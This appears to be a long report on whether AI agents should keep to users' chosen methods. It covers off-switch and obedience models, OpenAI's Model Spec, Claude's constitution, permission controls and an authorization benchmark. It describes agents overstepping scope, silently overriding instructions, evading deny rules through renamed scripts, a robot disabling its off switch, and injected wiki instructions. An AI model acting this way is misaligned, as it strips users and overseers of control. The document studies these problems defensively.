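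A second objection is that choosing takes effort. People use agents to save work, and an assistant who came back to ask about couriers would have defeated the purpose of the manager's request. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that techniques for learning people's preferences demand significant effort from them, and that more precise results take more effort. This is a reason not to make users state a method, but Ravi has already stated his, so following it requires no further decisions from him. The agent can fill the remaining gaps as the assistant did, by doing what it reasonably believes he would accept.

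A third objection is that if the agent is better than Ravi at fixing programs, he seems to have no more right to dictate its method than a patient has to tell a surgeon where to cut. *SpecEval* (2025) includes two sample answers to the question of whether advanced AI should follow instructions it considers suboptimal. The answer labelled bad predicts that AI systems will gradually take over decisions as they demonstrate better judgment, while the one labelled good describes them following human direction and supplying helpful context.

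The surgeon comparison supports the good answer more than it first seems to. A surgeon knows more about operations, but the patient decides whether to have one, and may refuse a blood transfusion that the surgeon recommends. Similarly, the agent can be an expert at repairing code without knowing what Ravi wants from the repair or what he knows about the other team. The agent's expertise still gives Ravi a strong reason to listen to it and, if he only wants a working program, to let it choose the method.

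Finally, a user's method can harm other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues say it would be unacceptable to make a self-driving car match the habits of an owner who drives 30 miles an hour over the limit. The owner's autonomy doesn't justify this, because speeding also endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Agency law makes the same exception by requiring agents to obey only lawful instructions.

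This objection succeeds, but it only gives the agent a reason to refuse a method that would harm others, not permission to use a method of its own. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all his savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help him do it. The adviser also may not quietly buy bonds instead. There are exceptions, such as a car that has to brake because discussing it first would kill someone. When there is time to report back, the agent can decline and explain why, which avoids the harm without taking over the decision.

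### When an order is a mistake

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out when a robot, meaning any autonomous system, would do better by disobeying. In its model, a human repeatedly orders a robot to take a particular action, and the robot decides whether to do it. Both want a high reward, which is a weighted sum θᵀφ of the action's features φ. Only the human knows the weights θ, so the robot has to infer them from her orders.

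The human is "noisily rational", meaning that she usually orders the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and worse mistakes are less likely. The probability that she orders action a is proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the action's value and β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her orders approach random choice.

Milli and colleagues then compare two robots. One is blindly obedient. The other uses all the orders so far to estimate the weights, and takes whichever action is best according to the estimate. They call the second robot's expected gain its *autonomy advantage*:

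Δ = E[ reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action ]

A robot that makes the best use of the human's orders never does worse than the obedient robot (Δ is never negative). It does better if the human makes mistakes, and the two behave identically if she never makes any. For example, a traveller who has asked for late-morning flights ten times might then order one at 5 a.m., although a 10 a.m. flight costs the same. The obedient robot books the 5 a.m. flight, while the other robot concludes that she probably mistyped.

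A robot that always follows orders has a Δ of exactly zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to gain anything. In the long run, the inferring robot follows only optimal orders. It eventually gains the most from very error-prone humans, but it learns from them more slowly because their orders contain less information.

This assumes that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which they varied the number of features the robot knew about. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and Δ could become negative, meaning the human would have been better off with blind obedience. For example, the traveller might have ordered the 5 a.m. flight to reach a hospital before her mother's operation. A robot whose model covers only price and departure time cannot represent this reason, so it treats her considered decision as a mistake.

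When the robot's model contained irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the true model, and it still gained an advantage. This is presumably because extra features give the robot more ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that designers err towards including too many features.

They also suggest a way to check for missing features. It applies to a robot that picks the weights under which the human's orders would be most likely. If its model is adequate, this robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, since some set of weights will usually make that order optimal. For a trial period, the robot obeys every order but also tests whether it would have followed each one had it been the first. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it should go on obeying. In the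 simulations, a robot with a ten-order trial period did better than one without the check when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The simulated humans were simple, and Milli and colleagues concede that real people are not noisily rational. An instruction from Ravi that looks pointless may be evidence of a gap in his agent's model of him. If the agent tracks only speed and test results, it can explain his instruction only as a mistake or a preference for slowness.

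### What an override is worth

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study a robot deciding whether to take an action whose value to a human, U, it doesn't know for certain. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or tell the human what it intends and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose Emily's agent is considering emptying an old mail folder. Emptying it is worth +10 to her if she no longer needs the contents, which is 90% likely, and −20 if she does, which is 10% likely.

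| What the agent does | If the action is good (0.9) | If the action is bad (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers, and Emily never errs | +10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defers, and Emily errs one time in five | +8 | −4 | 6.8 |

If Emily never errs, deferring is worth 2 more than acting, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to a standard result in decision theory that free, reliable information can't lower the expected value of a choice.

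If Emily misjudges one action in five, whether it is good or bad, she blocks some useful actions and permits some harmful ones. Deferring then averages 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.8, slightly less than the 7 from acting. The two are equal at an error rate of 2 in 11, or about 18%. If the agent were 99% sure that the action was good, deferring would become the worse choice once Emily's error rate passed about 2%. In this model, the case for deferring weakens as the agent grows more confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach.

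The pattern of errors also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, as Milli and colleagues do, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, if Emily wrongly blocks the good action one time in five, she wrongly allows the bad one only one time in seventeen. Deferring then averages about 7.1, slightly better than acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error.

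Making agents very unsure of what people want is an imperfect way to secure deference. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses such "humble" agents, which are more likely to ask for clarification. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. They also note that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might have a reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

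The game has a more basic limitation for someone who wants to make her own decisions. An action has the same value, U, whether the human allowed it or the robot bypassed her, so her override matters only for the information it gives about results. The game leaves out whether Emily would accept a slightly tidier or untidier mailbox in order to decide for herself. Giving her control a value of 1 would raise the value of deferring from 6.8 to 7.8 and make it the better choice, and experimenters have tried to measure this value in real people. The game also leaves out the time she spends answering, which would count against deferring. *EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, scores how well an agent preserves the user's meaningful control separately from how well it avoids harm.

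### Proxy or tool

How much an agent should defer to its user may also depend on what kind of agent it is. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish *proxy agents*, which represent their users and should act as the users would, from *off-the-shelf tools*, which exist to produce good outcomes and whose approach developers may set. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name is a proxy, and it misrepresents her if it takes risks she never would. Off-the-shelf tools are like investment funds, which experts design and customers choose between after seeing how each has performed.

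They write about attitudes to risk, which are one kind of preference about method, and illustrate the difference with a question. Suppose your financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with your retirement savings, and it leaves you with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. Have you lost anything you value? If caution was only your strategy for having money, you haven't. If you object to people gambling with your savings, you have lost something however the bet turned out. The first answer fits a tool, and the second fits a proxy.

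An agent can be a tool in one part of a job and a proxy in another. When Ravi's agent searches the code for the cause of the crash, he may want only the right answer. But when it submits changes under his name, his colleagues will treat them as his work and ask him to explain them.

Even a faithful proxy needs to know which preferences to follow. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish *stated* preferences, which a person reports, *revealed* preferences, which best explain what the person does, and *deep* preferences, which would best satisfy the person's deeper values and commitments. Ravi says he wants small steps, but he may rewrite whole modules when he fixes his own programs, and he may care most about having a program he understands well enough to repair next year.

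What users say and what they do can both mislead an agent. People are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, and their behavior may reflect a habit they'd like an agent to help them break. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that deep preferences might be the ideal target but are also the hardest to discover. They set deep preferences aside and suggest that where these differ from what users say and do, developers should impose limits that don't come from the user. For example, the reckless driver has told his car to speed, although his deepest preferences probably include staying uninjured. But the more freely an agent appeals to what users want deep down, the harder it is for users to contradict the agent.

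### Four positions on a slow repair

Ravi's case separates the main positions on this question because his method is inconvenient but hurts nobody.

The simplest position is to follow the user's method unless it harms others. On this view, the agent changes one function at a time for two hours, and Ravi doesn't have to justify himself. The rule is easy to check and protects him against an agent that is sure it knows better. But it lets the agent stay silent about a ten-minute rewrite that Ravi may not know is possible. The exception for harm can also be hard to apply. If the crash were locking customers out of their accounts, a two-hour delay would hurt them, and the agent would have to judge whether the harm was serious enough to refuse.

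Another position is that the agent should voice any disagreement and then follow the user's method. The agent tells Ravi that a rewrite would take ten minutes and pass the same tests, but that it will use his method unless he prefers the rewrite. Under a similar principle in *SIGMA* (2026), AI models should make clear any risks the person may not have considered, then respect the person's choice, because the person has to live with the consequences. The principle makes an exception for genuinely harmful conduct. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents have a duty to serve the user's best interests. This duty could conflict with what users ask for, but the proposal still treats the agent as an adviser and not a moral authority.

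Ravi only has to read one message to find out about the faster option. But if the agent raises the rewrite again after every function, he may give in just to make it stop. One clear objection is enough unless the agent learns something new, such as that his method is about to delete data.

A third position is that the user's method is evidence of a deeper goal. The agent might infer that Ravi wants small steps because he is afraid of breaking something, so it rewrites the module, tests it thoroughly and gives him a safe program in ten minutes. He should be pleased if that was his only concern. But if he wanted to follow each change so he could maintain the code, or was protecting the other team's program, the agent has failed him while believing it understood him. This is similar to the mistake with the 5 a.m. flight, except that Ravi insisted on his method.

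*Behavior Latticing* (2026), which presents a system for inferring people's motivations from their behaviour, warns that acting on these inferences can become paternalistic and suggests letting users edit what the system proposes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when, if ever, an AI system may resist what people say they want for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. It leaves both questions open. The agent doesn't need to answer either one in Ravi's case, because it can tell him its guess and ask whether it is right. Inference is more useful where he has given no instruction. For instance, if one of the tests fails at random, his evident caution is a good reason to run it again instead of deleting it.

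The remaining position is to let the user choose how much to delegate. Ravi could mark his method as binding, or as a suggestion that the agent may improve on. He could also fix the method for this program and leave it open for others. This respects his autonomy indirectly, because he decides whether to hand over the choice of method. A user who cares only about the result can leave the method entirely to the system. Ravi should be able to take the authority back at any time, as he could with a human agent.

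By insisting, Ravi has already made this choice for this job, so the agent should do it his way. The first two positions lead to the same conclusion. Only the third could justify a rewrite without telling him, and that would rest on a guess the agent could have checked with one question. It seems best to tell him about the faster way and then follow his instruction. The case would be harder if he had mentioned small steps once, months ago, in a settings file, because the agent couldn't tell whether he still meant it.

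A system that lets users choose also needs a default for those who haven't, and many users will never open the settings. Developers set this default, and it differs across their published rules and products.

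## What developers' rules and products let users decide

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a long document called the Model Spec about how its models should behave. Anthropic publishes a long constitution for its model, Claude. Both cover what the model should do when a user's wishes about method are unclear, look unwise or conflict with what someone else wants.

These documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but not of what their agents do. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually aims the Spec at the behaviour it wants zero to three months ahead. Training can lag behind a revision and can give a model unintended habits. OpenAI gave a similar warning when it revised the Spec on 29 October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

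The Spec also describes only the model. Users deal with the rest of the product too, including its settings, permission dialogs and stop buttons. This software can block an action the model was wrong to attempt, but it is usually much worse than the model at interpreting what the user meant.

### Whose instruction counts

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level. OpenAI calls this ordering the chain of command.

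| Level | Where its instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec itself | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | OpenAI |
| Developer | The company that built the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can also change the defaults |
| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and developers; users can also change the defaults |
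| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Spec | Anyone, even by implication |

Web pages, quoted passages and the output of tools have no authority of their own. If a website contains an instruction to forward the user's email, the agent should normally ignore it.

The model gathers every instruction that might apply, then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. Ravi's "change one function at a time" is a user-level instruction, so it outranks OpenAI's defaults about how to write code, but a company that built a product on OpenAI's model could overrule it.

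OpenAI illustrates this with an algebra tutor. The developer has told the model to guide a ninth-grade student with hints, one step at a time, and never to give the full solution. The student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the developer's instruction about how the student reaches the answer takes priority over the student's.

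OpenAI gives developers this latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules will be less competitive. Competition gives some protection to a person choosing between apps, but not much to a student whose school chose the tutor. Users may also be unaware of the developer's instructions. Ravi could conclude that the model had misunderstood him when it had followed a rule he never saw instead of doing what he asked.

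The defaults matter most to users who say nothing about method, and OpenAI makes some easier to change than others. Context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction. OpenAI puts truthfulness and objectivity at this level so that the model doesn't gradually drop them because of hints in the conversation, and so that anyone reading it can see when the user changed them.

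### Reading an instruction for its purpose

OpenAI tells the model to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions. Almost nobody who asks an agent to "clean up my desktop" wants it to delete every file, so the model should consider the context, the user's history and any plausible unstated preferences.

An agent that looks for the purpose behind an instruction might infer goals the user never asked it to pursue. OpenAI says the model should never pursue goals on its own that the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest ways to raise the matter, but it must not message the colleague itself.

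The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on intent. It organises the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values, because instructions don't cover every situation. The blogger thezvi compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

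He also quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which only follows instructions literally will fail in cases the user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides" what the user really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This rules out silently rewriting Ravi's module on the assumption that he only wanted a safe program. It would also stop Emily's agent from acting on preferences she won't form until Tuesday.

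Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new edition in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, however broad the instruction. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

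In another example, a user has given the model a standing rule to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and order the cake if he does. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking, since the rule was about his own impulses.

The user can lift the rule this easily because a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, at least by making their rules considerably harder to override. OpenAI's approach lets a user drop a rule that no longer suits him, but it gives little help to someone who made the rule because he expected to change his mind. He would need a restriction outside the conversation, such as a spending limit that takes a day to raise.

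### Scope and side effects

OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). One is to act within an agreed scope of autonomy, and the other is to control and communicate side effects.

An agent's scope covers which sub-goals it may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. Sometimes the product sets the scope, as when a programmer agrees to let the agent edit files by switching on an "auto-apply code" option. For larger jobs, the agent can propose a scope and let the user correct it.

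In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London from 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the agent to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the agent lists its assumptions. It will look for non-stop flights from San Francisco, reserve the hotel for three nights, arrange local transport, spend at most $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. The user never mentioned a budget, but because the agent states the limit it assumed, she can change it.

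Once she agrees, the October 2025 edition allows no exceptions to the limits, even for an out-of-scope action that seems to be in the user's interest, and Clubic found the new edition equally strict. If the task is impossible within the scope, or a wider scope would give a substantially better result, the agent should tell the user and ask. In the terms used earlier for Emily's attachments, the scope is a hard constraint, and the agent also reports what the forbidden route would gain.

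OpenAI also wants these scopes kept in a partly structured record, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, and a space for free text. A program can check a payment against the maximum cost, but only the model can interpret a free-text note such as "nothing too far from the river". Every scope must also include a timer, and when it runs out, the agent stops until the user agrees to a new scope. If the agent hands part of the work to other agents, they must keep to the same limits.

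Within the scope, OpenAI expects the agent to weigh side effects. The agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and in proportion to the task, and it should avoid bad surprises. The March 2026 explanation adds that the model should balance these considerations against finishing the task quickly and well. OpenAI therefore uses both of the encodings discussed earlier, with a firm limit at the edge of the scope and something closer to a penalty inside it.

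One example in the 2025 edition resembles Emily's case, except that the user has asked for the deletions. He tells the agent to unsubscribe him from newsletters he doesn't read and delete promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI's preferred response is to offer to show him the newsletters first and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Starting the bulk deletion straight away counts as a violation. Asking leaves the decision with the user, but he has to repeat a fairly clear instruction. OpenAI recognises this drawback and doesn't want confirmations for trivial actions, partly because users could start approving everything out of habit.

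The October 2026 revision moved control of side effects from root level to user level. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision also gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. At user level, someone who wants speed can explicitly tell the agent to be less careful about side effects. thezvi regrets the move, although he mentions that, according to Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. Developers can also override user-level defaults, so a company could presumably make its product less careful without the user asking.

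### The same repair under Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes helpfulness as attending to several aspects of what a person wants. *Immediate desires* are the specific results the person wants from a request, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. *Final goals* are the deeper reasons for the request. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but needn't fix them.

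*Background desiderata* are standards a response should meet even though the user hasn't stated them and might not think of them if asked. For a programmer, they include staying with the programming language the project already uses. Many preferences about method are background desiderata. The generic penalties for side effects were meant to approximate these preferences, but Claude is supposed to infer them from the situation, not from a formula.

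Anthropic also lists autonomy as a consideration, meaning users' right to decide matters within their own life and purview. The constitution applies this to a case much like Ravi's. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes and try to fix it their way.

OpenAI's rules lead to the same result for a different reason. Ravi's instruction limits the agent to changing one function at a time, so a rewrite of the whole module would be out of scope, however good it was. Since the rewrite would save nearly two hours, the agent should mention it and ask. If Ravi declines, the agent does the job his way. Both companies have therefore chosen the second of the four positions on his repair, in which the agent says it disagrees and then follows the user's method.

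OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ a little on whether the agent has to speak up. OpenAI tells the model to notify the user when a wider scope would substantially improve the results, whereas Anthropic's example only permits Claude to object. But elsewhere Anthropic asks Claude to volunteer information that a user would probably want, and Ravi would probably want to hear about a ten-minute alternative.

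The companies differ more in how they try to get the behaviour. OpenAI mostly writes rules and ranks them. Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions and otherwise explains its reasons, relying on Claude's character and judgment to apply them. thezvi thinks the October 2026 revision may have widened this contrast. Ravi can check a record of what the agent did to see whether it followed a rule such as "never leave the agreed scope", but this is harder with "respect his autonomy". Judgment has an advantage when no rule covers the case. If Ravi's remark about small steps is months old, for example, neither agent has a rule that settles whether he still means it, although OpenAI tells its model to lean towards treating earlier context as relevant.

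Under both documents, businesses that build on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models can restrict what their users can change, so users don't have the final say in every product. Claude, too, would probably give an algebra student hints.

### Why an instruction is only a request

An agent's work runs in a loop, and a control has a different effect depending on where in the loop it acts.

1. The software assembles a text for the model from the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any project files and the results so far.
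2. The model reads the text and produces either a reply or a *tool call*, which is a request to do something such as run a command or send an email.
3. The software decides whether to carry out the call.
4. The software adds the result to the text, and the loop starts again.

A written instruction enters at step 1. It makes the model less likely, often far less likely, to produce a forbidden tool call, but it can't stop a call the model produces anyway. A software rule acts at step 3, after the model has made its choice, and blocks any call it matches, regardless of what the model has understood or forgotten.

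A software rule is limited because it checks only what it was programmed to check. In another of Clubic's examples, a company has told the model to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. One month the supplier's bank details change, which is a common sign of fraud. OpenAI wants the model to stop and check, but a simple program that approved every payment below $5,000 to that supplier would send the money. A careful user would still want the program as well as the model's judgment, because the program would reliably block a payment of $5,001 that a model might reason its way into making.

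### Requests, project files and permission rules

Ravi's simplest option is to state his method in the request. This takes effect immediately and needs no setup, and he can correct it at any point with another message. The instruction normally lasts for one conversation, and sometimes less. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT conversations can grow too long for the model to process, and the software then keeps only the newest and most relevant parts of the history. Ravi may not know which parts are gone, and could scroll up and see his instruction while the model was working without it.

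To avoid repeating himself, he can write his preferences in a project file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. AGENTS.md serves the same purpose for OpenAI's Codex and a number of other coding agents. Ravi's file might contain these lines:

```
- Change one function at a time and run all the tests after each change.
- Don't push anything to the shared repository.
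- Ask before installing a new package.
```

If Ravi stores the file with the code, his colleagues' agents will follow the same rules. But the file still enters the loop at step 1, as text. The software doesn't check whether the agent obeys it, so calling it a configuration file would be misleading. The file can also go out of date or contradict itself, and the model then has to guess which line Ravi still cares about.

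Ravi's own project file expresses his wishes, but a file that came with code he downloaded expresses a stranger's. Under the Model Spec, text that reaches the model through a tool has no authority by default. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. In one of the Spec's examples, a user tells the agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but someone has tampered with the page to add orders to disable two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrative access. The agent should stop and ask.

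Ravi can get a firmer guarantee from permission rules. In Claude Code, he can list the tool calls that the software should allow, those it should ask him about and those it should deny:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(npm install *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

When the model proposes a command, the software checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. With these settings, the tests run without interruption, installing a package opens a dialog, and pushing code to the shared repository fails. The rules stay in force until someone edits the settings.

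Rules now enforce two of the three lines in Ravi's project file. The line he cares about most, "change one function at a time", has no rule because a program can't tell from a command's name whether the agent is following it. He could write a small program that inspects each edit and rejects any that touch two functions, but few users would go to that trouble. Rules based on command names usually make it easy to enforce preferences about which tools an agent uses, but not about how it does the work.

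Rules of this kind also match a command's wording and not its effect, so they might miss a script that the agent writes to push the code, because the script has a different name. According to thezvi, the October 2026 Spec tells the model not to get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action, but that is again a request. A sturdier solution is to give the agent no password or key for the shared repository, so that it can't push by any route.

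### Letting another model decide

Asking the user about every unlisted command would be safe in principle, but users get tired of it and approve things without reading them. Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces many of these dialogs with a classifier, a separate model that examines actions the agent proposes. The software carries out the actions the classifier accepts and blocks the others. If an action is blocked, the agent has to find another way or return to the user.

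Unlike a fixed rule, a reviewer of this kind can take the user's request into account, so it could let the agent delete a folder in one task and block the same command in another.

Auto mode combines the two types of control. The agent can't ignore the verdict, because the software enforces it at step 3, but the verdict comes from a model that can misread the user. It may allow an action she would have refused or block one she wanted. An ask rule lets her decide about each action, whereas with auto mode she decides once to let the classifier do it and may never hear about the individual cases. That could be an improvement for someone who wants only to avoid damage, but someone who wanted to make the decisions herself has handed them to another model.

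### Plans and purchases

A plan lets the user see the method before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, introduced in March 2026, can show a plan at the start of its response and let the user change course while it is still working. Claude Code's plan mode is stricter, because the agent reads the code and proposes a plan but doesn't edit the code until the user approves the plan.

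A plan would have shown Ravi the disagreement at once. He would have seen that "Rewrite the image module, then run the tests" was not what he asked for, and he could have corrected it in a few seconds. A plan is also a good place for the agent to mention the faster route.

The work an agent does may not match the plan the user approved. A line such as "update the related files" could cover two files or two hundred, and the agent may discover halfway through that the plan is based on a mistake. In plan mode, the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan, but it doesn't then check each edit against the plan. Whether the edits follow the plan depends on the model, unless the user has turned some of the plan into permission rules or a spending cap.

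Payments have stricter controls. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 to let an agent it calls a "dot" make purchases. Before the agent pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The checkout uses a substitute payment credential, so neither the agent nor the business sees the real card number.

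This would have prevented the mistake in Long and Chilton's flight example, where the agent quietly paid with the traveller's personal card. It also deals with a weakness in Emily's planning file, where the agent might find its own way to make "approved" true, because an agent can't supply its user's fingerprint. The wallet is less useful against errors that don't appear on the screen. A traveller can approve the right total on the right card for a hotel in the wrong part of town, and getting the money back depends on the hotel, or on the card's protections if the dispute qualifies.

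### Preferences the system picks up

The controls described so far require the user to decide something in advance or when the agent asks. A system can also learn from what the user has said and done. ChatGPT keeps some of this in its memory, and the October 2026 Spec has a new section on using context.

Infobae reports an example in which a user wants help comparing job offers and has previously mentioned that she values predictable hours. The model may use that preference if it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. thezvi describes a similar case with higher stakes. A user tells an agent to order chicken pad Thai for under $20, and an old order confirmation in his email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the agent to ask whether he would like a note added, rather than ignore the allergy or share private medical information with a new restaurant without his knowledge.

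If an agent learns a user's preferences, she does not have to write rules, and the effort of writing them was one of the objections to honouring method preferences at all. The agent can also learn wishes that she might never have put into words. But a correction is ambiguous. If Ravi undoes a large edit, he may dislike large edits in general, or just that one because it contained an error. An agent that draws the wrong lesson will apply it to later jobs, and Ravi may not connect the new behaviour with something he did weeks ago.

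A learned preference is also the hardest control for the user to inspect. A permission rule sits in a file and a plan appears on the screen, but a preference the model has inferred may show up only in its behaviour. OpenAI's instruction that the model make its assumptions visible is meant to help, but it is only an instruction, and the software doesn't block an action just because it conflicts with an inferred preference. If Ravi's wish for small steps is important to him, he should write it down.

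### Stopping, taking over and undoing

When these arrangements fail, the user has to override the agent. A stop button makes the software reject further tool calls, so the agent can't begin another action even if the model would have continued. Unless the software treats a typed "stop" as a command, it is just another message to the model, which may not process it until the current step has finished. OpenAI tells its models to respect stop-work requests and make sure any sub-agents do too. The October 2026 edition also has explicit guidance on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown. These instructions help when there is no button or when it fails to reach a sub-agent, but the button is better when the model doesn't follow them.

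Pausing works like stopping, except that the agent keeps its place, so the user can read what it has done, change her instructions and let it continue. Neither control can recall an email the agent has already sent, and if the agent has started a long job on a remote server, that job may continue after the agent stops.

Because stopping halfway can do harm, OpenAI asks the model to plan for interruption before it does anything irreversible. The model might make a backup, try a dry run, or record what it has done and how to reverse it. A safe stop therefore depends partly on what the model did before the user pressed the stop button.

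Taking over means the user does the next step herself. ChatGPT Agent, for example, had a browser that the user could take control of, which was useful for entering a password or choosing a seat. While she has control, she fully decides the method. The main drawback is that when she hands control back, the agent may not know what she changed or why, so it can undo her work or repeat a step unless she explains. She also has to work with whatever the agent did before she took over.

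Undo is the only one of these controls that can reverse what an agent has already done, and it can restore only what the software saved. Claude Code saves checkpoints of the files it edits and can return them to an earlier state. The checkpoints don't cover every change made by commands the agent runs, so a file that a command deleted may be lost unless the user has another backup. A mail program can restore a deleted message until the trash is emptied. If the agent posts code on a public forum, no software can undo the disclosure to people who have already read it.

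OpenAI's preference for reversible actions matters even to a user with a good undo button, because she has to decide beforehand, with a rule or an approval, on any action that can't be undone.

### The controls compared

The table gives the usual arrangement for each control. Products vary, and several of these controls work best together.

| Control | When the user decides | How long the choice lasts | Who enforces it | How it typically fails |
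|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the request | At the start, or in a later message | Usually one conversation | The model | The model misreads it, loses it in a long conversation or follows a developer's rule instead |
| Project file | Before any task | Until someone edits the file | The model | The file goes out of date, or the model overlooks a line |
| Allow or deny rule | Before any task | Until someone edits the settings | The software | The agent reaches the same effect through a command the rule doesn't match |
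| Ask rule or purchase approval | Just before the action | One action, unless the user chooses to extend it | The software | The user approves without reading, or the dialog omits what matters |
| Automated review | When switching it on | While the mode is on | The software, acting on a second model's verdict | The reviewing model misjudges what the user would accept |
| Editable plan | Before the work, sometimes during it | One task | The software may hold back the start; the model follows the plan | The plan is vague, or the work departs from it |
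| Learned preference | Never explicitly, unless she corrects it | Until the system forgets or revises it | The model | The system draws the wrong lesson from a correction |
| Pause or stop button | During the work | Until the user restarts the agent | The software | The user notices too late, or a job elsewhere keeps running |
| Takeover | During the work | Until the user hands back control | The software | The agent misunderstands what she changed |
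| Undo | Afterwards | Until someone changes the restored item again | The software | It has no record of the change, or the effect has already reached other people |

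## Tests of whether agents keep to the user's method

To test whether agents keep to the user's method, researchers give them jobs on simulated computers, record every step, and check the record as well as the result. Some tests count how often an agent does something the user never authorized. Others give the agent a list of rules about how to work and count how many it follows.

### How often agents exceed the job

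Zhang and colleagues built their test, AuthorizationBench, from authorization contracts, which list the actions outside each assignment. They began with 44 cases of agents exceeding their instructions, drawn from news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers. They turned each case into a task an agent could carry out, then produced 242 variants by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation. The 286 tasks cover ten areas, including travel, finance, healthcare and software.

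Every task gives the agent some reason to overstep. The instruction may not specify where the job stops, an old instruction may look as if it still applies, or a forbidden shortcut may take fewer steps than the permitted route. In 118 of the tasks, the agent encounters text planted to misdirect it. The forbidden action is always technically possible but never necessary to finish the task. The agent can also write to a simulated user, played by another AI model, who replies only when contacted. This user refuses anything outside the contract and never volunteers where the limits are.

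Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at a low and a high setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. They ran each model in three *harnesses*, the software that runs the loop around a model and carries out its tool calls. The 24 configurations produced 6,864 runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged each run from its record.

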